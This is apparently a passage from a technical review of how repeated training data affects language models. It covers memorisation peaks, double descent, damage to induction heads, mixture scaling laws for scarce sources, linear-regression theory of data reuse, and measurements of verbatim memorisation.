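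Repetition did the most harm at a middle number of passes. A large subset seen a few times and a tiny subset seen very many times both did little harm. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was 0.1% of the data seen about 100 times. This raised its held-out loss to about that of a model with 340 million to 400 million parameters trained only on new text. Leaving out the repeated 10% would have done much less harm.

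The number of passes that did the most damage was lower for larger models. At 1,220 passes, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters did about as well as models 0.55 times their size trained without repeated data, while a model with a billion parameters did as well as one 0.8 times its size. At 122 passes, models below 100 million parameters were almost unharmed, and the damage was greatest at around a billion parameters. In each case the damage was greatest roughly when the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, meaning that the model had memorised it. The team suggests that developers track this loss as a warning sign.

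From these trends, the team predicted that seeing data just twice would harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They did not take this number literally, because it assumes training on 100 billion tokens, far fewer than such a model normally gets, and because training past the point of worst performance helped in their own runs.

### Double descent

The peak is a form of double descent, which some of the C4 models also showed as the number of epochs grew. Belkin and colleagues described the pattern in 2018 for decision trees and small neural networks. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises around the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. The usual explanation is that a model at this threshold can fit every example only with a function that varies erratically between them, while a larger model can fit them with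 a smoother function.

Hernandez and colleagues saw double descent within single training runs as well as across repeat counts. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, seen between 100 and 10,000 times, the held-out loss of some 800-million-parameter models fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again. With 50% repeats, the rise became a long plateau. Models trained on Python code showed a similar region of poor performance, although its boundaries were noisier.

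Earlier work on double descent mostly concerned models that could fit their whole training set. In these experiments, a model can memorise a small part of its training data and get worse at predicting new text, even though nearly all the other training data appears only once.

### Copying and induction heads

Repeated data harmed copying more than general performance. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring the loss on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel repeated 11 times in a row. A model that copies well has a low loss on the later copies because the text already appears in its context. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful number of passes, models copied as badly as clean models (those trained without repeats) with a third as many parameters. On general held-out text, the same models did no worse than clean models 1.15 times smaller.

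At the peak, extra copies of the paragraph did not help a two-layer model. The result was about the same with a passage of 125 characters instead of 1,463, so the model had trouble with copying, not with long inputs.

The researchers connected this to induction heads. An attention head is a part of the network that passes on information from the earlier tokens that matter for the next prediction. In an induction head, two attention heads work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. If "Pot" came before "ters" earlier in a passage, the next "Pot" makes "ters" more likely. This works on any text, even random tokens, so it does not depend on the model having stored the wording.

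Repeated sequences of random tokens test induction heads directly, because a working head should attend to the token that followed the same prefix earlier. With 3% repeated data, the score for this behaviour fell to the level of a model trained without repetition that was, on average, 1.47 times smaller. At higher repeated shares, induction heads no longer suffered more than general prediction, but copying did at every share tested.

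The failure is easy to see in the smallest models. One-layer models have no induction heads and copy by a simpler association between tokens. At the last three mentions of "Potters", a one-layer model trained on new text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while the version trained with repeats gave it less than 4%. The difference was less clear in two-layer models. The model trained with repeats did slightly better on some names, but it gave the "ley" in "unDursleyish" a probability of 0.4%, compared with 68% for the model trained on new text.

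### From generalising to memorising

Hernandez and colleagues infer that memorising the repeated subset displaces general procedures such as copying. They give a rough calculation of why training might favour this. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and memorised text has a loss near zero. If the larger model memorises 10% of its training text but predicts the rest only as well as the smaller one, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly less than 2.0. Training minimises the average loss, so it can favour memorisation even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

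The same arithmetic suggests a limit on the damage. If the subset makes up a share f of the training text, memorising it lowers the overall training loss only while the loss on other text stays below 2.0/(1 − f). The loss on other text can therefore rise by up to 11% when f is 10% and about 3% when f is 3%.

The team proposes that the damage peaks in the middle because the worst subset is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to take up much of its capacity. A larger subset seen only a few times is too much to memorise, and a tiny one takes up little room. This remains a hypothesis because, although memorisation, poor copying and weak induction heads appeared together in the experiments, the team did not measure how many parameters the memorised text occupied. They also investigated whether the induction heads had become weaker or other heads were interfering, but found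 no clear evidence for either.

Some of the damage persisted after later training. The team pretrained an 800-million-parameter model on 90% repeated tokens at the most harmful repeat count, then trained it on Python code. It soon forgot the repeated text but still did worse than a model trained on the code from scratch. The gap was equivalent to a 1.6-fold cut in model size. These experiments did not vary dropout, weight decay or the stopping point, and changing any of these might reduce the harm. The repeated subset was also a random sample, while developers who repeat text on purpose usually pick text they think is better than average.

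### The same test with Chinchilla budgets

The main Anthropic experiment trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is 125 tokens per parameter for an 800-million-parameter model and 100,000 for a one-million-parameter model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reran the test with token budgets closer to current practice. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages, with a standard budget of 20 tokens per parameter. For most sizes they also tried budgets from a quarter to four times that size. As in the Anthropic experiment, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated subset, with up to 20,000 passes over it.

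Held-out loss peaked again. At the worst number of passes, it was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than in a run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. Hernandez and colleagues' rough figures put the increase at nearly 10% in their worst 800-million-parameter run, close to the limit set by the memorisation arithmetic. Neither study explains the difference. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a small amount of weight decay, smaller models and a different corpus, and any of these could have contributed.

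The worst number of passes fell from about 1,400 for the 34-million-parameter model to about 155 for the largest. The fitted rule is

R_peak ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^(−0.96)

so a model twice as large is most vulnerable at about half as many passes. For 800 million parameters the rule gives 66 passes, reasonably close to the 100 or so that Hernandez and colleagues found with a very different budget.

The exponent depends on what counts as a parameter. The embeddings and the output layer hold 85% of the parameters in the smallest model and 51% in the largest. Leaving them out of the count widens the range of model sizes from tenfold to 34-fold, and the exponent would then be about −0.6.

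The training budget hardly changed the worst number of passes. This counts against the idea that the peak occurs where the subset fills the model's capacity. If capacity were the limit, the worst subset should be about the same size in short and long runs. But with a fixed 10% share of repeated data, a run 16 times as long that peaks at the same number of passes has a worst subset 16 times as large. The worst subsets were also small relative to the models. The 344-million-parameter model's worst subset had 4.5 million tokens, or 76 parameters per token, and the 34-million-parameter model had about 680 parameters per token. The number of passes a model needs to memorise a text may therefore matter more than the room the text takes up. A simple linear regression with duplicated examples also produced a peak, which shows that the effect does not require a language model.

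Both studies are weak evidence about much larger models. Under the fitted rule, the worst case for an 8.7-billion-parameter model is about seven passes, but Muennighoff and colleagues' model of that size, trained with dropout, lost only 0.5% after four passes over its entire corpus. At about 62 billion parameters, the rule gives a worst case of a single pass, which is impossible because a single pass involves no repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues interpret the trend as evidence that the ability to memorise grows faster than compute, and do not treat it as a prediction at that scale.

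### How a small rise in loss wastes a third of the compute

Chudnovsky and colleagues also asked how much compute a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss as a run damaged by repeats. They call the difference, as a share of the damaged run's compute, the compute-equivalent loss. At the standard budget it was 19% for the smallest model and 33% for the largest, so the worst 344-million-parameter run did no better than a run without repeats that used two-thirds as much compute.

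To convert loss into compute, they fitted a curve to six runs without repeats, one for each model size:

L = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^(−0.317)

The constant 2.365 is the loss floor, written E in the Chinchilla law. For the largest model, C is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the curve gives a loss of 2.93, of which only 0.56 depends on compute. Losing the equivalent of 33% of the compute raises the loss by about 0.076, which is 2.6% of the total but 13.5% of the part that depends on compute. Because that part shrinks slowly as compute grows, offsetting the rise takes 1.135^(1/0.317) ≈ 1.5 times the compute. The damaged run has therefore wasted about a third of its compute.

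The same conversion explains why the waste grows with model size. For the 34-million-parameter model, the curve gives a loss of about 4.8, roughly half of which more compute could remove. The 19% of compute that this model effectively wastes corresponds to a rise of about 3.5% in loss, which is a bigger rise than in the largest model. The larger models waste more compute mainly because their loss is closer to the minimum that compute can reach, where any given improvement takes more compute.

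This makes the percentages sensitive to the estimated floor, which comes from fitting a curve with three free constants to six runs. The curve misses those runs by up to 0.015, and at the largest model size an error that big corresponds to about 8% of the compute. Each combination of model size, budget and repeat count was also run only once. The peak appeared across many such runs, so it is much more certain than the figure of 33%.

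### Repeating a subset up to 32 times

Teams that repeat text on purpose seldom go beyond a few dozen passes, far fewer than the number that harms small models most. Chai and Xiong studied this range with a 45-million-parameter model trained on 805 million tokens of web text, code or books. They filled a share f of the training tokens with a subset that the model saw R times, and trained three versions for each of nine combinations of f and R. On every source, every combination did worse than a run of the same length on new text, and the loss rose with R when f was fixed.

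They fitted the excess loss as

excess loss ∝ f^1.63 · z_sub^0.53

where z_sub is their variable z, with R and U counted for the subset alone. The formula they had fitted to whole-corpus repetition, scaled down by f, overestimated the cost about fourfold.

The fit becomes simpler when the training length is fixed. The subset then contains fD/R unique tokens, so z_sub grows roughly as R²/f, and the excess loss grows roughly as f^1.1 · R^1.06. This is almost proportional to f × R, so a subset that makes up 10% of the training tokens and is seen 20 times should raise the loss about as much as one that makes up half of them and is seen four times. Chai and Xiong found nearly the same relation directly, with an exponent of 1.06 on f × R, in a wider set of runs with models of 59 million to 2 billion parameters. That fit was looser, with a coefficient of determination of 0.68.

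They also estimated that the excess loss on web text stays below 0.01 bits per byte for up to about 2.7 · f^(−0.87) passes, which gives the following limits.

| Share of training tokens that are repeats | Passes before the excess reaches 0.01 bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 9 |
| 10% | 20 |

Repetition raises loss less when it is spread over more of the data. Chai and Xiong compared runs in which half the tokens came from a subset seen twice with runs in which a third came from a smaller subset seen four times. Both had the same number of unique tokens and the same number of extra exposures, but loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher when the repeats were concentrated in the smaller subset. The difference is small, but the concentrated runs had higher loss in all 18 paired comparisons.

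Comparing such plans in the middle of a run can give the wrong ranking. Halfway through training, seeing half the text 32 times raised the loss by 0.116 bits per byte, while seeing all of it eight times raised it by 0.068. By the end, the increase was larger for the whole-corpus plan, at 0.169 compared with about 0.14. The order changed only in the last tenth of training.

All of these experiments copied documents word for word, but real corpora also contain pages that say the same thing in other words. According to Chudnovsky and colleagues, *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), by Kazdan and several of the same researchers, argues that larger models recognise more documents as duplicates of one another. If this is right, the repeated share of a corpus depends on the model as well as on the text. A small model might learn something from a reworded news story that is nearly a plain repeat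 for a large one, so deduplication rules tuned on small models could leave too many copies in a large model's corpus.

### Mixing a scarce source into plentiful text

Partial repetition looks much better when the repeated text is the text the team cares about. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* describes more than 2,000 runs by a team at Apple, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiment, the team mixed between 50 million and a billion tokens of German with English web text that never repeated, and measured the loss on held-out German. The number of passes over the German text is

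R = h · D / U_target

where h is the German share of the training tokens and U_target is the number of unique German tokens.

For each pool of German text, there was a best share of German in the training data. Smaller shares gave the model too little German, and with larger ones the German loss fell and then rose. The best number of passes over the pool grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. Both shares amount to about 20 passes, because the larger model trained on about five times as many tokens. At the same training length, larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

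Mixing helps only because German is scarce. With about 60 billion German tokens, enough that none had to repeat, a higher German share always gave a lower German loss.

The Apple team fitted a formula that extends the effective-data idea to a mixture:

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh, with D_eff = (1 − h)·D + τ·D_T

D_T is the effective amount of German after the usual discount for repeats, τ is the value of a German token relative to an English one, and γh is a penalty for a high German share. The German part of D_eff levels off with more passes, but the English part keeps growing. The team fitted the formula to the first half of training and tested it on the second half. It reached an R² of 0.95 on German there, compared with 0.78 for a version that counts repeats as new text.

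Choosing a mixture is a harder test of the formula than predicting a loss. The formula's recommended share would waste a median of 26% of a run compared with the best share, while the version that ignores repetition would waste 88%. When a version of the formula was fitted to the smaller models and applied to the 539-million-parameter one, it wasted 58% of the run for German.

The same approach helps to decide how strictly to filter. Quality mattered when the amount of text was equal, but repeating the best 1% of a web corpus, only 26 million tokens, led to a higher loss than using a wider, slightly worse band. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 for the top 1% and 2.33 for the slice from the 90th to the 99th percentile of quality. That slice had also overtaken the slice from the 95th to the 99th after about 5 billion tokens. With ten times as much text in every band, the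 95th-to-99th slice stayed ahead throughout, because none of the wider bands had to repeat much.

The team also trained on two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, together with general web text. The best plan used about 30 passes with the smallest pools and fewer than seven with pools 25 times larger. A wide range of repeat counts came within 10% of the best plan in compute terms. Applying the two-source formula to each source separately gave 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over the papers. This beat the best plan from a search that kept the two sources in proportion to their size.

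These counts come from checkpoints along runs in which the team kept the learning rate constant, so that repeat counts within one run would be comparable. Production runs lower the rate at the end, which could somewhat change the best number of passes.

### Choosing the mixture from small runs

Teams usually choose a data mixture by testing several in short runs and using the best one in the full run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show why this fails for a scarce source. If a source of 100 million tokens fills 30% of a 4-billion-token run, the model sees it 12 times. In a test run one-sixteenth as long with the same mixture, the model sees only three-quarters of the source, once. Because the test run repeats none of the source, it cannot show any harm from repetition, so it favours a larger share of the source than the full run can use. The small proxy runs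 for Olmo 3 had this problem with mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues instead cut the source by the same factor as the run, so in the example the source shrinks to 6.25 million tokens and the short run again makes 12 passes. They tested this on Wikipedia articles and on biomedical abstracts, each about 120 million tokens, mixed with web text. For five model sizes, they searched for the best share of web text at full length and then checked how closely a run one-sixteenth as long could predict it. The table gives the error in the predicted share for Wikipedia, where an error of 0.10 means, for example, choosing 60% instead of 70%.

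| Model size | Short run with the full source | Short run with a reduced source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.85 is almost the worst possible. Matching the number of passes removed most of this error for every size except the smallest, and the results for biomedical text were similar.

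Another remedy is to keep the full source, run tests of several lengths and extrapolate the trend in the best share. At 1.17 billion parameters, two lengths gave an error of 0.09 and four gave 0.014, which is lower than the error with the reduced source. But for each mixture tested, two lengths use 19% of the tokens of a full run and four use 94%, compared with about 6% for the single reduced run. With three sources, one reduced run was not enough, but two lengths with matched passes found the best mixture for the 757-million-parameter model.

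Even with the same number of passes, a source cut to a sixteenth has a sixteenth of the unique tokens per parameter, which makes each repeat more harmful according to Chai and Xiong's fit. A small model that performs well on the full source may therefore overfit the reduced one, which could explain the error of 0.55 at 30 million parameters.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) considers whether a team that wants a model for one field should add that field's text during pretraining or afterwards, by training a finished model further on it (fine-tuning). It argues that relying on fine-tuning alone often costs more overall, even when someone else has paid for the pretraining, because the team needs a larger model to get the same results, and a larger model costs more every time someone uses it. It recommends mixing in the special text as early as possible.

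Mixing in special text early means repeating it more, so the paper also models overfitting. It splits the held-out loss into the training loss, which falls as a power of the number of pretraining tokens, and the gap between training and held-out loss, which rises as another power. Their sum has a minimum, and a few pilot runs are enough to estimate, without a full search, when the held-out loss will start to rise for each share of special text. The method resembles the additive penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, except that the falling term is the loss on text the model has trained on.

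### Why a small share tolerates more passes

A source that makes up 2% of the training text can be used for 20 passes without much harm, while a corpus repeated in full often gives the best results at four or five. Chai and Xiong's relation explains much of this difference, because in it the excess loss depends on the product of the repeated share and the number of passes. The table applies the relation to results from this section and from whole-corpus repetition. Across the shares and model sizes Chai and Xiong tested, the product reached 1.65 to 4.07 before the excess loss passed 0.01 bits per byte.

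| Experiment | Repeated share (f) | Passes (R) | f × R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple team, 539M parameters, 50M German tokens | 1.9% | 20 | 0.4 | Lowest German loss |
| Apple team, 101M parameters, 50M German tokens | 9.5% | 19 | 1.8 | Lowest German loss |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 8.7B parameters | 100% | 4 | 4 | Loss 0.5% above new text |
| Hernandez and colleagues, 800M parameters | 10% | 100 | 10 | As weak as a model half the size |
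| Chudnovsky and colleagues, 344M parameters | 10% | 155 | 16 | A third of the compute wasted |

The product cannot fully explain the damage, because it keeps growing at high repeat counts, where the damage shrinks again. It also leaves out the number of training tokens per parameter, which differed greatly between these runs. It does show that the Apple team's 20 passes and the 100 passes of Hernandez and colleagues were very different amounts of repetition.

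New text also limits memorisation. If the model memorises the repeated subset in a way that worsens its other predictions, its loss rises on all the new text in the same run. By the arithmetic of Hernandez and colleagues, memorising 2% of the text lowers the total loss only if the loss on the other 98% rises by no more than about 2%. When the whole corpus repeats, there is no such limit, and training can keep lowering the training loss by memorising, even if the loss on held-out text rises. The Apple team describes the English text as a regulariser for this reason.

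Whole-corpus studies also differ in that they usually compare repeated data with fresh data. In the German experiments no more German was available, so the alternative to a twentieth pass was more English. English teaches a model much less about German, so a repeated German token can be worth far less than a new one and still be the best use of the next training step. A best count of 20 passes therefore means that the twentieth pass still helped more than additional English, but we can't infer much from it about how close that pass came to being as useful as new German text.

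## Mathematical models of repeated data

Researchers find it hard to trace why repeated data first helps and then harms a language model, so they also study models simple enough to solve exactly, mostly forms of linear regression. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features and measures its error by the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The number of weights corresponds to a language model's parameter count N, and the number of distinct training examples corresponds to the number of unique tokens U.

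### How much new data a repeat replaces

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines the effective reuse rate, E(R, U), as how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to give the same error as R epochs over U examples. Each run uses its best constant learning rate. If four epochs over a million examples gave the same error as one pass over 3.3 million, the rate would be 3.3. In the effective-data formula, this ratio depends only on R.

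In their main setting, each label is a weighted sum of N features plus random noise. Training starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them after every example, in a new random order each epoch. The proof assumes bounded inputs, a non-zero true weight for every feature, a number of epochs that grows no faster than U^0.1, and some minimum variation along every direction of the data. A direction is a feature or a combination of features, and it is strong if the data vary a lot along it. For large U, the theorem is:

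E(R, U) ≈ R, when R is much smaller than ln U

E(R, U) ≈ (λ_avg / 4λ_min) · ln U, when R is much larger than ln U

λ_avg is the average variance of the data across directions and λ_min is the smallest. Early epochs therefore count in full, later ones add nothing, and the plateau rises with the size of the dataset.

The error has three sources. Some signal remains unlearned when training stops. The weights also jitter, because each update follows the noise in one example, and this jitter is proportional to the learning rate. The dataset also contains a fixed sample of noise, which leaves an error of σ²N/(2U) even after a perfect fit, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Doubling the epochs lets training cover the same distance at about half the learning rate, which halves the jitter just as doubling the data would. More epochs don't reduce the error from the fixed sample of noise. A single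 pass at a constant learning rate ends with an error larger than this by a factor that grows with ln U, and repetition can remove at most that factor.

The next table applies Yan and colleagues' approximation of the error to a simple case where the variance in every direction, the true weights and the noise variance all equal 1, so the number of features cancels out.

| Epochs | Reuse rate, 1 million examples | Reuse rate, 1 billion examples |
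|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 4.13 | 5.43 |
| 16 | 4.37 | 6.08 |
| No limit | 4.42 | 6.23 |

The fixed noise has little effect at two epochs because the best learning rate is high enough for the second pass to overwrite about 98% of the first pass's changes to the weights. With 16 epochs and a million examples, each pass overwrites only 47% of the earlier changes, so the model keeps refitting the same noise.

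The dependence on dataset size comes largely from the constant learning rate. If the learning rate decays during training, a single pass ends within a constant factor of the floor, so the gain from repetition has a limit that does not grow with U. Yan and colleagues point this out, but leave open how the reuse rate approaches that limit.

They also solve a case without noise. Each example contains a single feature, and the features follow Zipf's law, so a few are common and most are rare, as with words. One pass is too short to learn the fainter features, and repeats help until the model has learned every feature that occurs in the data. It can't learn the rest. In this case the plateau grows as a power of U instead of a logarithm. The exponent was 0.28 in their simulation, so ten times as much data nearly doubles the plateau.

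### Do larger corpora tolerate more epochs?

To test the idea on language, Yan and colleagues trained a model of about 330 million parameters for 100 epochs on corpora of 200 million to 2 billion tokens, and compared it with a single pass over 200 billion tokens. They recorded the epoch at which the reuse rate first fell below three-quarters of the epoch count. This epoch followed 0.80 · ln U + 5.21, where U is the corpus size in billions of tokens, which gives about 3.9 epochs for the smallest corpus and 5.8 for the largest. The trend was steeper with a falling learning rate. That result relies on fitted curves from a few runs per corpus, but it suggests that the constant learning rate is not the only cause of the pattern.

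Chai and Xiong's critical epoch count also rises with training tokens per parameter. But in Yang and colleagues' runs at a fixed model size, the best number of epochs fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew tenfold.

Yan and colleagues look for the point where repeats lose a set fraction of their value, while Yang and colleagues look for the lowest loss. In Yang and colleagues' study, an epoch over the smallest corpus, 10 million tokens, was also only 76 updates. Fourteen epochs over it came to about 1,100 updates, compared with about 6,900 for nine epochs over the largest corpus, so the larger corpus did support longer training when measured in updates.

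### Strong directions first, noise later

Yan and colleagues' error can level off but never rise, since they choose the best learning rate for every epoch count. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, analyse training that can run too long. They rank the directions of the data by strength and assume that direction i has variance i^(−a) and contributes i^(−b) to the signal. Training learns strong directions faster, so after L updates the model has learned roughly the first L^(1/a) of them. If the model has enough parameters, its error above the minimum is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

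error ≈ 1/L^((b−1)/a) + L^(1/a)/U

The first term is signal the model has not yet learned. The second is noise it has fitted, about 1/U for every direction learned. For a million examples, and the values a = 2 and b = 1.5 that Lin and colleagues use in their simulations, the formula gives:

| Passes | Directions learned | Unlearned signal | Fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
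| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

In early passes, the model mostly learns signal. In later passes, it fits directions where the signal is so weak that noise outweighs anything left to learn, and the error rises to three times its level after one pass. Lin and colleagues prove that repeated examples are as good as new ones, up to constant factors, until the number of passes reaches about U^(a/b − 1), which is 100 here. This requires the signal to be spread over many directions (a > b). If it is concentrated in the strong ones, a single pass with a well-chosen learning rate already does as well as repetition can in the table's case.

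The same order of learning explains why stopping early helps. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) shows that, in a linear network, the input directions with the least variance in the training sample take the longest to learn and harm generalization the most.

In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solved a random-feature model, a network in which only the last layer trains, and showed that reusing data gradually opens a gap between training and test loss. Yang and colleagues extended this theory to repeated epochs in a fixed order. When the model has exactly as many parameters as examples, its expected test error eventually grows with the square root of training time, even with clean labels. The growth stops if the two numbers differ. The growing part of the error is variance between models trained on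 the same data with different random features.

### Verbatim copies and missing features

Chudnovsky and colleagues built a regression model of partial repetition to test whether a peak in loss at an intermediate number of copies requires a transformer. A large set of features determines the label exactly, but the learner is given only N of them, so the contribution of the others looks like noise. The training set contains n examples that appear once and d examples that appear R times each.

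An ordinary least-squares fit returns the true weights plus an error, because the hidden contribution happens to correlate with the visible features in a finite sample. With R different examples, these accidents partly cancel, and the variance they add to the fit grows in proportion to R. With R copies of one example, the hidden contribution is identical every time, nothing cancels, and the variance grows as R². The expected test loss, as a multiple of the hidden signal's variance, is

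1 + tr[(C_u + R·C_d)⁻¹ (C_u + R²·C_d) (C_u + R·C_d)⁻¹]

The matrices C_u and C_d summarise the visible features of the unique and repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. R² appears only in the middle, where the noise enters.

A small case shows how the peak in test loss arises. Suppose a model has N = 100 weights and 10,000 training rows, of which n = 9,000 are unique and 1,000 are copies of a few examples, each repeated R times. If the repeated examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, each adds about (n + R²N)/(n + RN)² to the test loss, and each weight they don't constrain adds 1/n.

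| Copies of each example | Repeated examples | Added test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.019 |

Each repeated example distorts the fit more as its number of copies grows, until the model has memorised it. After that, extra copies add no further distortion, while the number of distinct repeated examples keeps falling. The damage peaks when R is about n/N, here 90. At that point the fit has removed half of its error on each repeated example. Total test loss rises by less than 3% at the peak, from 1.010 to 1.038, but a clean dataset of only 2,600 examples would give the same loss. Deleting the copies would leave an added loss of 0.011.

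Chudnovsky and colleagues confirmed their formula with simulations, in which learners with more weights were most vulnerable to larger repeated pools, as in their language models. The resemblance is weaker under the conditions of their language-model experiment, where the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size. In the simplified case above, n/N would then stay constant, so the worst number of copies would be the same for every model and would double if training lasted twice as long. In the real models, the worst number changed with model size but hardly changed with training length.

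### What good regularisation can remove

The regression results so far use no penalty on the weights. Ridge regression adds one, λ times the sum of the squared weights, and is the linear counterpart of weight decay. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues prove in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that with the best λ, expected test error never rises as the number of examples grows. They assume Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction. They also prove that, with the best λ, expected test error never rises as the model grows.

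The proof considers the error separately in each direction of the weight space. Without a penalty, noise of variance σ² adds σ²/γ² to the error in a direction where the sample has strength γ². When the numbers of examples and weights are nearly equal, some γ² are close to zero and the error becomes very large. With the best penalty, λ = Nσ²/‖β‖², where N is the number of weights and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights, the term becomes σ²/(γ² + λ), which is at most σ²/λ. An extra example never decreases any γ, so every term stays the same or shrinks. For 500 weights, 550 examples, σ² = 0.25 and ‖β‖² = 1, the unpenalised fit has an expected error of about 2.6 above the noise. The best ridge fit has an expected error of at most 1 above the noise, which is the error from always predicting zero.

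*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) extends the result to learners that miss some features, finding that the best ridge fit beats the unpenalised one throughout. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to random-feature models, where error falls steadily as features or examples are added. It also shows that on many tasks with power-law structure, near-optimal performance requires a training error far below the test error.

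These theorems cover new examples and larger models, not copies, and their guarantee can fail when noise differs between directions. Nakkiran and colleagues give an example with one clean feature and one rare, very noisy one, in which the best ridge fit does slightly worse with two examples than with one (8.18 against 8.16). Verbatim copies create the same kind of imbalance. In the worked case with 100 copies, the directions of the repeated examples would need a penalty about 50 times as large as the other directions, but ridge regression applies the same λ to all of them. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect stronger weight decay to reduce the rise in loss when a whole corpus repeats, but less reason to expect it to fix the problems caused by a heavily copied subset.

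### What a matching curve proves about cause

The regression models reproduce the main shapes seen in language models, including early epochs that are almost as useful as fresh data, a plateau or a later rise, and a peak at a middle number of copies. None of these shapes therefore requires attention, depth or text, but a language model's curve may still have a different cause, because different causes can produce similar curves. Loss rises because of fitted label noise in Lin and colleagues' model, chance effects of random features in Yang and colleagues', and hidden features in Chudnovsky and colleagues'. A stricter test is whether a model predicts how the turning point moves with model size and training length, and the copy model does poorly on it.

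The order of the data is another test of these mathematical models. A least-squares fit depends only on how often each example occurs, and Yan and colleagues' proof covers only data reshuffled every epoch. Neither result explains why Chai and Xiong's language models did much worse when trained on each block of text several times in a row.

All of these models also keep their features fixed, whereas a language model learns its own. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) goes further and gives an exact account of repeated passes when the label depends on the input through a few unknown directions that the model must find. Its inputs are still random vectors, so the model has no counterpart to the copying ability that repetition damaged in language models. Most of the models also use squared error rather than cross-entropy,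 which penalises a confident wrong guess much more heavily. Lin and colleagues name logistic regression, the simplest model trained with cross-entropy, as a next step for the theory.

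## Tests of what models remember from repeated text

Researchers use "memorisation" for three abilities in language models, and a model can have one without the others. Suppose a training page contains the sentence "Anya Forger was born in Princeton". The model may recite the page word for word when given the beginning. It may predict the page better than similar pages it never trained on, without being able to recite it. Or it may be able to answer "Where was Anya Forger born?" More passes over the text improve the first two abilities, but they can leave accuracy on such questions near zero.

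### Reproducing a passage word for word

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable if a model reproduces it exactly after reading the k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must choose its most probable token at every step. They tested 50-token passages, about 25 words each, on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. A random sample would have contained too few heavily repeated passages, so the team drew 1,000 sequences for each length and each range of copy counts, up to about 900 copies.

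In this sample, the share of extractable passages rose roughly in proportion to the logarithms of model size, number of copies and prompt length. A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of them after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450, so a test with short prompts misses much of what a model can reproduce.

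Any good model can guess some passages, such as number sequences and stock phrases. As a control, GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text, received the same prompts. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. In a random sample of the Pile, where most text has few copies, the rates were much lower. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the last 50 tokens in 7% of cases, the smallest in 4% and the largest GPT-2 in 2%.

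Larger models also recalled more in other model families, but the level of recall varied widely between families. The OPT models, trained on a deduplicated corpus that partly overlapped with the Pile, recited far less of the Pile. Even a 66-billion-parameter OPT model recited less than the smallest GPT-Neo. There is therefore no fixed number of copies that makes a passage extractable in every model.

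According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers still commonly test memorisation by giving a model a 50-token prompt and requiring an exact match on the next 50 tokens, so one wrong token counts as complete failure. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters using a score for partial overlap, because exact matches were too rare at the smaller size, and finds that the smaller model memorised less.

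### Copies, epochs and the rest of the corpus

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters without using prompts from the training data. They then counted how often 100-character sequences from the training text appeared in the output. A sequence with ten copies in the corpus appeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. For a 117-million-parameter model, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often sequences appeared, regardless of how many copies the corpus contained.

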